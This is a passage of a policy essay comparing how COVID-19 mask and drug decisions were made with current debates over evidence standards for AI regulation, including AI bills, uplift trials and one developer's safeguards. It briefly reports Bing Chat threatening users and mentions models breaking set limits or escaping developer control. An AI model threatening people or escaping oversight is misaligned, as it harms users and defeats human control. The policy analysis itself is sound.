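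RECOVERY was quick partly because it counted deaths, and about a quarter of its patients died. At that rate, a trial needs about 4,400 people per group to detect a one-tenth reduction. A mask trial in which 2% of people catch the virus needs 73,000 per group to detect the same relative reduction. RECOVERY's patients were also in hospital, where nurses gave them the drug and records showed who died. Treating one patient does not protect the others, so the researchers could randomize individuals. Mask researchers had to randomize whole villages to measure source control, the protection a mask gives to people other than its wearer.

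Drug trials also had institutional support. Companies normally can't sell a drug without trials, so hospitals, funders and regulators know how to run them. The RECOVERY team kept its paperwork short and enrolled more than 11,000 patients in under 12 weeks. No agency had the job of testing masks, and nobody needs a license to recommend them.

Even so, doctors changed much of their practice without waiting for trials. *Chapter 10* of the UK chief medical officers' technical report on the pandemic called formal studies the gold standard, but noted that much of the early fall in deaths came before them, as clinicians tried new approaches and spread those that seemed to work. Doctors can easily reverse a change in bedside care, and they soon see how the patient does. But without trials it is hard to know which changes saved lives.

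### How to test during a rollout

Governments often end up doing something close to covering half the population, because they can't supply everyone at once. Suppose a country has 120 districts, and enough masks and staff to start a campaign in 20 of them each month. Officials have to put the districts in some order, and if they draw it by lot, researchers can compare districts that have started with districts that are still waiting. On average over the six months, the campaign covers a little more than half the country, which is close to the model's option of covering half.

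Researchers have to compare districts with each other in the same month. Comparing each district before and after its start date would mix up the effect of masks with that of the season, or of a lockdown that began at the same time.

Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design. Health workers in the Gambia used it to introduce the hepatitis B vaccine, starting in 1986 and adding areas in random order over about four years. They did not have enough vaccine for every child at the start, so some children would have had to wait even without a trial.

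A staggered rollout by district would have worked less well for masks. Travel between districts would blur the difference between those that had started and those that hadn't. The number of districts also limits the trial's statistical power, however many people live in them. Once the last district has started, no comparison group remains, so researchers can't measure effects that take longer to appear.

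Officials can also stagger the end of a rule. When England dropped its mask requirement, it could have picked some regions by lot to drop it a few weeks before others, and researchers could have learned how much difference the rule was making. Where masks are compulsory everywhere, officials can vary the type of mask they hand out or how hard they promote it, as researchers did in Bangladesh.

Greenhalgh was right that governments rarely test mass measures by experiment, but a few did so during the pandemic. In May and June 2020, researchers in Oslo randomly assigned 3,764 people to have access to reopened gyms or not. Infections were too rare at the time for the trial to show much. A 2021 trial at 201 English schools and colleges was more informative. Half kept sending pupils home for ten days after contact with an infected person, and half let them stay if they tested negative every day.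 Infection rates were similar in the two groups. The school trial compared an existing rule with a less burdensome substitute, which is easier to defend to parents than withholding protection.

### Respirators in hospitals

British hospitals also had to choose between acting and waiting. Almost everyone agreed that staff near COVID-19 patients should cover their faces, but people disagreed about whether surgical masks were enough or staff needed FFP3 respirators.

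From April 2020, the Infection Prevention and Control Cell, a group of experts from the NHS, government departments and health agencies, drew up the national guidance on masks. The guidance generally reserved respirators for procedures that officials believed released many fine particles, such as putting a tube into a patient's windpipe. Staff giving other care wore surgical masks.

In December 2020, just after scientists detected the Alpha variant, the cell discussed changing this. The BBC's *High-grade masks evidence weak, Covid inquiry told* reports that the minutes appear to show disagreement. Colin Brown of Public Health England said that the understanding of airborne spread had changed, and proposed moving to FFP3 masks in all healthcare settings "whilst we are awaiting evidence". Another document, an exhibit published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), also suggested considering more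 precaution where doubts remained about new variants and airborne spread.

Susan Hopkins, chief medical adviser at the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), defended the other position before the Inquiry in September 2024. Healthcare Management's *High grade face masks caused 'significant harms', Covid Inquiry hears* reported that she said the evidence that respirators protect better than surgical masks was weak, and that officials would have recommended respirators if it had been strong. She also said that wearing respirators for long periods caused significant harm, including ulcers, dehydration and trouble breathing. According to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, she suggested that the choice of mask mattered less than core infection control.

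Her description of the evidence was fair. UKHSA's *The role of respirators and surgical masks in mitigating SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, an overview of reviews published up to May 2022, found mixed results from studies at high risk of bias.

The first randomized trial to compare surgical masks with N95 respirators against COVID-19 came out in November 2022. Mark Loeb and colleagues assigned 1,009 health workers at 29 sites in Canada, Israel, Pakistan and Egypt to wear either surgical masks or fitted N95s for ten weeks. In the surgical mask group, 52 of 497 (10.5%) caught the virus, compared with 47 of 507 (9.3%) in the respirator group. The hazard ratio (the infection rate with surgical masks divided by the rate with respirators) was 1.14, with a confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.69.

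Loeb and colleagues had decided in advance to call surgical masks "noninferior" if the data ruled out a doubling of infections compared with respirators. The masks passed this lenient test, but the interval still included a 69% increase in infections. Comparing respirators with surgical masks instead gives a ratio of 0.88, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.30, about as imprecise as the Danish result for surgical masks. To have a good chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in infections, the trial would have needed about 3,000 people in each group, six times as many as it had.

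This result is so imprecise that the conclusion depends on who has the burden of proof. If surgical masks are the default, nobody has shown that hospitals should pay for respirators. But respirators are the default for some other airborne diseases, and if hospitals start from that standard, they still lack evidence that surgical masks are a safe substitute.

The break-even rule does not give a clear answer either. If the difference in the trial was real, about 84 people would have to wear respirators for ten weeks to prevent one infection. If each person used 100 respirators, each costing 2 pounds more than a surgical mask, preventing an infection would cost about 17,000 pounds, slightly less than the 20,000 pounds we assumed it was worth in the earlier example. This calculation leaves out the discomfort and sores that respirators cause, but also the benefit of protecting patients whom an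 infected nurse would infect.

Better evidence was possible. Loeb and colleagues enrolled their first participants in May 2020 and published two and a half years later, which is longer than the whole period in the timing model. But the NHS employs more than a million people, and its hospitals had enrolled thousands within weeks in the RECOVERY trial. They could have given respirators to randomly chosen wards as supplies grew. Instead, Pulse reported, the government ordered a stop to buying more FFP3 respirators from June 2020, which the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, called "perplexing" in its evidence.

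### The Inquiry's rule on the burden of proof

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its report on the health services on 19 March 2026. Its press release, *We coped, but only just* (2026), said the initial guidance on infection control was flawed because it assumed that the virus spread by contact and failed to consider how far it also spread through the air.

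Hallett's first recommendation in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* is that future healthcare guidance should account for all plausible routes of transmission "until sufficient evidence emerges to rule out specific routes". The body that drafts the guidance should include experts in how viruses spread and explain the reasons for each precaution. Hallett (2026) also asks health agencies to judge risk by the setting and how easily the disease spreads, not only by the procedure a patient is having. A separate recommendation is to train more people to check that respirators fit.

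Under the old guidance, people who suspected airborne spread had to prove it before hospitals took precautions. Her rule moves the burden of proof to officials, who must have evidence against airborne spread before they leave out airborne precautions. This is sensible for a new disease, because evidence about how it spreads will be scarce at first and staff may die in the meantime. But it is very hard to prove that a virus never spreads by a certain route. Officials will have to decide what counts as plausible airborne spread and as sufficient evidence against it, and the recommendation defines neither.

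The Inquiry did not apply the same rule to equipment. Tonkin (2026) reports in *‘Almost superhuman’ staff saved NHS from Covid disaster, inquiry finds*, an article for the BMA, that the Inquiry found no conclusive evidence to support respirators for healthcare staff. Staff may therefore have to assume that a virus is airborne without being entitled to the masks designed for airborne particles.

These positions do not strictly contradict each other. Hospitals can take airborne spread seriously and still decide that ventilation, or keeping infected patients apart, is a better use of money. But those measures do little for a nurse leaning over a coughing patient, because the nurse breathes the same air as the patient however well the ward is ventilated.

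The BMA welcomed the precautionary approach, which matched its own position, but Tonkin reported that it was disappointed about respirators. The BMA pointed to studies in which FFP3 masks protected staff significantly better than surgical masks.

The Covid-19 Airborne Transmission Alliance (CATA), which campaigned for better protection of health workers, was more critical. In its final letter to members, CATA (2026) described the findings on airborne spread and the cautious approach to transmission as vindication, but noted that the report did not mention the precautionary principle by name. In the British Occupational Hygiene Society press release *COVID-19 Inquiry Report Leaves UK Unprepared for Future Airborne Threats, Experts Warn*, CATA objected that the Inquiry's call for "more research" denied staff protection they were legally entitled to. It added that nobody had given credible evidence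 that surgical masks protect as well as respirators.

CATA was right on that last point, and the Loeb trial does not fill the gap. But CATA's letter also accused Hopkins of claiming that respirators are no more effective than surgical masks. In the press reports, she said the evidence that respirators are better was weak, which is a different claim and easier to defend. CATA also had less reason to treat research and protection as alternatives, because where staff now wear surgical masks, a trial that gave respirators to half the wards would protect more people than current practice does.

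The argument has continued outside the Inquiry. In January 2026 a group of experts asked WHO to make respirators the standard in healthcare, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Face masks ‘inadequate’ and should be swapped for respirators, WHO is advised* (2026).

The British government told Parliament in March that it was committed to learning the Inquiry's lessons (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Its detailed reply, *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 3 report* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026), was published on 14 September and covers all ten recommendations and the further action the government planned. Among other things, the government promised a program of psychological support for health workers that could expand in a pandemic (Bone, 2026, *Healthcare professionals will receive 'clear and scalable' psychological support*).

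### When a demand for trials is reasonable

In an emergency, it is reasonable to demand a trial before acting if four conditions hold:

1. Someone is running the trial, or has the money and staff to start it.
2. The answer will come early in the period that the decision covers.
3. The trial is large enough that a disappointing result would change the decision.
4. The measure is likely to fail, or it is costly, harmful or hard to withdraw.

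Hydroxychloroquine met all four conditions in March 2020, but the advice that April to wear cloth masks in crowded places did not. The Danish trial, the only one about to start, was too small to settle the matter, and the advice imposed little burden and was easy to withdraw. A mask mandate that stays in force for years comes closer to meeting the conditions, because there is time to test it and its burdens add up. Trial advocates therefore had a better case against open-ended mandates than against the April advice.

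Demanding a trial first is unreasonable when nobody intends to run one, because the demand then amounts to rejecting the measure for good. It is also unreasonable when the measure passes the break-even rule and the harm is growing so fast that most of the benefit will be gone before the results arrive. And there is little reason to delay a measure for a trial that could run just as well during the rollout.

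A government that acts first can still accept part of the burden of proof. It can fund a test of the measure from the start and set a date when the measure will end unless the evidence supports keeping it.

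## Calls for proof before regulating AI, and the replies

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. He said regulation must be based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had opposed the bill, partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. Critics of this position answered much as the mask advocates had in 2020. They said waiting for strong evidence is also a choice, and that some of the evidence may come too late or never.

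### Who wants evidence first

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collected these and similar statements to criticize them. They described a mixed group of politicians, investors and academics who are reluctant to adopt far-reaching rules without compelling evidence. One of them, Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep the existing rules until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison has little marginal risk if any search engine would explain it too. Measuring marginal risk requires a comparison with life without the new technology, much as a trial requires a comparison group.

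*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Newsom had asked for advice, has since adopted "evidence-based AI policy" as an official aim.

One reason for caution is that lawmakers may guess wrong and then find the law hard to change. Many rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. But developers now also improve models by letting them compute for longer before they answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warned that this may make training thresholds less effective. A law with such a threshold could miss a dangerous model and burden a harmless one, and correcting it could be slow because major legislation usually takes years.

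### Risk estimates without a track record

If AI had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a few decades, preventing that would be a top priority for governments. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, asked how anyone could arrive at such a number. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to work out how often large ones occur. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no reliable theory of it, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgment.

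Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. Among the AI experts, a quarter said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

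Narayanan and Kapoor argued that past accuracy, which is normally a good reason to trust a forecaster, is not a good reason when the events are rare, because the usual scoring rules hardly penalize someone who says 1% when the true chance is one in a million. In one of their examples, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1% is worse than a perfect one.

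That number is so large because the example scores rare and common events together. Checking the rare ones separately takes far fewer forecasts. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the forecasts are probably too high, because true 1% chances would produce at least one event about 95% of the time. But nobody has 300 past forecasts of AI catastrophes to check, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about extinction therefore holds, although they exaggerated how hard it is to judge forecasts of rare events in general.

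Narayanan and Kapoor also argued on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine, and that a guess is not enough. They gave the example of restricting open models, which anyone can download and run. Such a rule would hurt the people and companies that benefit from these models. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

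Narayanan and Kapoor argued that nobody can reliably estimate the risk of extinction from AI, then immediately wrote that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase that risk. A reader fairly objected that this uncertainty is as much a reason not to rely on a low estimate as a high one.

Narayanan and Kapoor did want governments to act, through policies that do some good on balance even if the risk from AI is negligible. This is a stricter test than people apply to other risks. People buy smoke alarms, for example, even though an alarm would be a waste of money if the risk of fire were negligible. Their test would reject many measures that are worth taking against a moderate risk.

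A government can often decide without an exact probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agreed that there is little empirical evidence on catastrophic AI risk, but noted that policymakers can ask experts for more than probabilities. They can also work backward from the cost of a measure, as in the break-even rule for masks. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion:

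- A reporting rule costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of the catastrophe by a tenth. It breaks even if that chance is 0.1%.
- A pause in AI development costs $1 trillion and prevents the catastrophe entirely. It breaks even only if the chance is 10%.

Someone who does not know whether the chance is 0.5% or 5% can still support the reporting rule and oppose the pause. The weak point in this calculation is the assumed effect of each measure, which may be as hard to estimate as the risk.

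### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues object to how unevenly researchers collect evidence, not to evidence itself. Because of this unevenness, a high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some kinds of risk. Some evidence also stays inside companies. In February 2023, for example, users found that Microsoft's new chatbot, Bing Chat, sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

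Other harms are hard to measure. Researchers can easily test whether a model makes openly hostile statements about a group, but subtler biases in how it describes that group are harder to detect. Researchers' interests also affect what gets studied. In a study of 100 influential machine-learning papers, the values expressed were overwhelmingly about how well systems perform, and seldom about users' rights or ethics.

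A record of past safety is also weak evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. Nine successes rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above about 28%. Engineers had warned about the tenth launch, though, so the disaster resulted as much from ignoring evidence as from lacking it.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay a ban, but they consider it a reason to adopt reporting rules at once, because the reports would supply the missing evidence.

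They listed 15 goals for such rules. Among other things, governments could:

- require developers to register their most advanced models, including those they use only internally
- require independent experts to assess the risks and report their methods and findings
- require developers to monitor models after release and report serious incidents promptly
- require developers to document whether and how they can shut a system down
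- protect employees who report violations
- let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors

The last of these goals is meant to correct a bad incentive. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write about dangers in their products, because a plaintiff could use the document in court. If every developer had to keep safety records, and courts could compare them, a company would gain less by not recording dangers.

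By their count, the European Union fully met nine of the 15 goals and partly met five in February 2025. Britain and Canada each met only one, because each had a government institute for AI safety or security.

Casper and colleagues expected developers to complain about the burden, and answered that the largest companies had already promised to do much of what the rules would require. But if companies would do that work anyway, the rules would add less evidence as well as less burden. They would help mainly by letting outsiders see the results and by holding companies to their promises.

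The burden also varies greatly between the goals. Registering a model is mostly paperwork, but a thorough independent assessment takes experts, time and access to the model. European law requires such demands to be suitable, necessary and not excessive, as *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explained. Process rules therefore need some justification, but usually much less than a ban.

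Another objection is that reporting rules will lead to restrictions. Casper and colleagues answered that if this happens, it will be because the reports persuaded lawmakers. This is a strong reply to people who say they want policy to follow the evidence. It is inconsistent to oppose restrictions for lack of evidence while also opposing rules that would produce it, just as it would be to call for a randomized trial and then refuse to let anyone run one.

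### Is AI like tobacco?

Casper and colleagues printed three statements and invited readers to guess who made them. One came from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another came from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against climate action, and the third from Lofgren's letter about SB 1047. Their point was that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

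Similar wording proves little, however, because in 2020 people used much the same words to argue, rightly, against giving patients hydroxychloroquine before a trial. A better test of the comparison is how strong the evidence was and who controlled it.

The tobacco industry was disputing much stronger evidence than exists for an AI catastrophe. The doctor testified a year after the US surgeon general had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and smoking was already killing people. Even many people who worry about an AI catastrophe admit that the evidence for it is thin. The comparison with tobacco works better for harms such as AI-assisted fraud and fake intimate images, which Bengio and colleagues describe as well documented.

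Control over the evidence is more similar. AI developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, and they pay for much of the research. Casper and colleagues cited a study in which most of the computer science professors examined had at some point received money from or worked for large technology companies. They also criticized a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, and 16 co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy. Five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. This is a good reason to read the article skeptically, though it does not show that the argument is wrong.

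Industry also influences policy. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by US state policy committees, found that industry voices carried disproportionate weight. The reports hardly ever considered slowing or refusing AI adoption.

But some AI companies openly call their products dangerous, which tobacco companies did not do in 1965. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* giving governments legal authority to block dangerous models. The comparison with tobacco is therefore a good reason to distrust industry-funded reassurance and to demand companies' internal records, but not to assume that AI will be as deadly as cigarettes.

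Casper and colleagues end by quoting S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, since the demand for proof about COVID-19 drugs led to quick answers from the RECOVERY trial.

They did not compare AI regulation with the mask dispute. That comparison would have been a useful test of their argument, because the demand for mask trials did not come from an industry defending a product. Narayanan and Kapoor mentioned COVID-19 only in passing, as a subject on which researchers had tested a way of scoring forecasts.

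### The evidence dilemma

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues described an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks appears slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

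They traced the difficulty to four causes:

- Researchers cannot reliably predict or explain what a model will do.
- Developers keep much of what they know private.
- Competition rewards speed, and other people bear much of the harm.
- Governments and research institutions work more slowly than AI develops.

The AI case differs from the timing model for masks, in which a government that waits six months gets an answer. Waiting gives AI researchers time to improve their methods, but it does not give governments access to a company's private test results. Casper and colleagues are right that governments need rules to obtain that kind of evidence.

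An earlier edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described two ways to ease the dilemma: plans in which new evidence of danger triggers specific precautions, and requirements that developers provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive, because a developer could then release the model under the first approach but not the second.

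In July 2025 Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including Narayanan, took a middle position. They still wanted evidence to guide policy but acknowledged that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had exploited uncertainty. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require large companies to disclose more about their safety practices, track harm after release, and protect independent researchers from legal threats. This time they disclosed their ties to companies.

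They also favored measures that would help whether or not AI makes an existing danger much worse. Criminals exploit many software security flaws without AI, so fixing those flaws passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test of being worthwhile even if the risk from AI is negligible.

Bommasani and colleagues suggested agreeing in advance on which stronger measures should follow particular findings. People who disagree about whether a dangerous ability will appear in two years or twenty can still agree on what to do if it appears. The approach depends on tests that would detect the ability in time.

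On rules that produce evidence, this position is very close to that of Casper and colleagues. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what developers may do. Bommasani and colleagues noted that standards of evidence vary between fields. Health policy relies mainly on trials and observational studies, while economic policy also uses theory and forecasts. Health policy has a system for rating evidence, called GRADE, but they thought comparable methods for AI were still at an early stage.

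*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates how good the evidence on loss of control is and whether it supports or counts against the risk, without assigning a probability to the harm. Where the evidence is weak, it recommends policies for gathering more, such as independent risk assessments and incident reporting.

### The standard of proof in two bills

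By autumn 2026, Congress was considering rules for catastrophic AI risks. Senator Amy Klobuchar, who was working on a bill with two Republicans, told Semafor in September that "we need to act now and not wait". Any law that can stop an AI model must specify who has to prove what.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. As Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported, it would let the government block a model only if four conditions held:

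1. The risk is foreseeable and imminent.
2. It involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
3. It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.
4. The Commerce Department proves its case to a federal court.

The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The court would consider that harm when deciding whether the risk was large enough, but it would not have to compare it with the harm of blocking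 the model.

The draft therefore puts the burden of proof on the government, and if the evidence is inconclusive, the model stays available. In June, Anthropic had proposed letting governments block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. That test is easier to meet than the draft's, because a risk can be significant long before it is imminent.

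One argument for a demanding standard of proof is that a government with the power to block models could use that power against companies it dislikes. Hashim thought the draft came from a company the executive branch had targeted. Requiring a court's approval reduces that danger, but a court could provide the same protection while applying a lower standard of proof.

Under the break-even rule, requiring an imminent risk could prevent court orders that would be worthwhile. Rijo (2026) reported in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that an order would last 45 days and that the bill has a revenue test of $500 million. A developer with that much annual revenue, all of it from one model, would lose about $62 million if a court blocked it for 45 days. If revenue is a fair measure of the cost, blocking the model is worthwhile when the chance of preventing $1 billion in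 damage exceeds about 6%, but a court might well not consider a 6% chance imminent.

Blocking a model that earns $20 billion a year would lose about $2.5 billion in revenue, so preventing $1 billion in damage would not justify it, even if the damage were certain. Revenue is only a rough measure of the loss, since customers may switch to another model or may lose more than they were paying. But the example suggests that no single standard of proof suits every model.

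The draft would also make early guesses hard to correct. Hashim noted that it never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. It would override some state laws, so stronger rules would mostly have to come from Congress. A weak law can therefore entrench bad guesses too, although people usually raise that concern when they oppose strict regulation.

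Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that Anthropic's draft bill did not include everything the company wanted in law, partly because some of its ideas were too new (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic also said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach. It would outlaw AI systems far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Under such a ban, the government would have to show that a system has a listed trait, but not that it is about to hurt anyone, because Congress would already have decided that the trait is too dangerous to allow.

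Banning AI systems that have listed traits makes the law easier to enforce before a disaster, but it depends on choosing the right traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November 2026 that the ban would criminalize AI that already exists. If a listed trait is common in harmless systems, the ban would impose large costs and prevent little harm. The ban is also the most restrictive kind of substantive rule, and even Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can be a reason to delay such rules.

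Other proposals put the burden of proof on developers. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) lists several, including one that would require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets the regulator's standards. The reasoning is that developers should have to show they comply because they know more about their models than regulators do.

This rule resembles Hallett's rule for hospitals, which requires precautions against airborne spread until officials have evidence against it, and it has the same difficulty. Bengio and colleagues wrote that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behavior. If regulators demanded such assurances, they would in effect ban advanced models until the science improved. If they accepted less, they would have to decide how much evidence of safety is enough.

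## What can be tested about AI risk, and how far the mask comparison holds

The evidence of safety that a regulator can reasonably demand depends on what researchers can produce. Randomized trials can answer some questions about AI. But nobody can run a trial of the worst outcomes, such as people permanently losing control of an advanced system, because the trial would risk causing them.

| Question | Is a randomized trial possible? | Other evidence |
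|---|---|---|
| Does a model help beginners with dangerous laboratory work? | Yes, on safer stand-in tasks | Written tests, attempts at misuse |
| Will a model break limits that people set for it? | Only in artificial situations | Incidents, records of what models did |
| Could an advanced system escape human control for good? | No | Argument, warning signs in current models |

### Trials of AI help in biology

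An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task relevant to harm. The best-known trials concern biology, because a chatbot that can coach a beginner through laboratory work might also help someone make a pathogen. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported what was then the largest public uplift trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants worked without a teacher on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

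Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. The relative risk was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI reducing the success rate by about three-quarters to AI making it more than two and a half times as high. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

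The AI group did better on smaller steps. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an analysis they devised afterward, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

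Written tests gave a much clearer result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 beginners worked on biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The study was only partly randomized, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, but this probably can't explain a fourfold difference.

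These two results differ much as filter tests and mask trials do. A chatbot that raises test scores may be of little help to someone with no laboratory practice. Both groups in Hong's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that people learn manual skills more easily by watching than by reading.

### Weaknesses shared with the mask trials

The Danish mask trial was large enough to detect a halving of infections but not a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues had a similar problem because they planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and both turned out far lower. They estimated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the formula used earlier for mask trials, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had. At 156 hours per person,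 a trial of that size would take about 100,000 hours of laboratory time.

An average can also obscure the few people whose results matter most. Suppose AI let one beginner in a hundred succeed who would otherwise have failed. A group of 77 beginners would include no such person 46% of the time. A security agency would still worry about that person, because a single attacker could do great harm.

Low adherence is a weaker explanation for the result. Most participants attended nearly every session, and the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Heavier users did no better at growing cells. But people can use a tool often and still use it badly, much as they can wear a mask below the nose. Two-fifths of the AI group never showed the models a photograph of their work. In Zhang's study, models working alone often scored higher than beginners who had the models' help, so the beginners were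 not getting the best answers the models could give.

The laboratory trial was better than the mask trials in some ways. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI, and they measured samples instead of asking participants how they felt. Only four people in the internet group reported using AI tools.

The trial's most serious limitation was that its AI models were already being replaced when the results were published in February 2026. A surgical mask bought in 2023, by contrast, worked much like one bought in 2020, although the virus had changed. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that his company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials". That is a reason to doubt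 that the 2025 result still holds, but outsiders would need the numbers from those trials to judge how much it has changed.

People who read "no significant difference" in the mask trials as "no effect" concluded that masks were useless. The same mistake in an uplift trial makes a product look safe, and in both cases the mistake favors doing nothing.

### The safeguards of May 2025

In May 2025, before any of these results existed, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, though it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Under the company's safety policy, a model needs the stricter protections if it reaches a defined level of dangerous ability, or if the company can't yet show that it is far enough below that level. In effect, the policy puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe, as the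 Covid Inquiry later did with the claim that a virus is not airborne.

The safeguards were meant only to stop the model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to protect the model from theft. Classifiers, separate programs that screen questions and answers, blocked a small class of dangerous information. They needed moderate extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic could remove the safeguards if later tests showed they were unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, did not get them.

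Anthropic's decision to activate these safeguards resembled the April 2020 advice on masks in that the danger was uncertain but grave, and the measure was cheap and reversible. Anthropic was also better prepared than governments had been. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had begun work on the safeguards when its previous model did not require them. Most governments had not prepared for a mask shortage, so their first advice had to protect hospital supplies.

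Waiting for a trial would have gained Anthropic little. Hong and colleagues let participants use Claude Opus 4 without the classifiers, so their trial was directly relevant to the decision. But they published almost nine months after the release, when METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was already reviewing a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Their result was also too imprecise to rule out a doubling of participants' success. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic acted partly because of its own earlier trial. They also noted that some previous uplift studies had only eight to ten participants.

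However, a precaution only works if someone keeps it running. Anthropic later disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists. Outsiders could not have seen this gap, whereas mask researchers could at least send observers to count how many people wore masks.

The rule was also easy to follow because Anthropic could still release the model. Withholding a model on the same evidence would have cost the company far more. Critics quoted by Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had since dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance of safety. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

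### Results that go out of date

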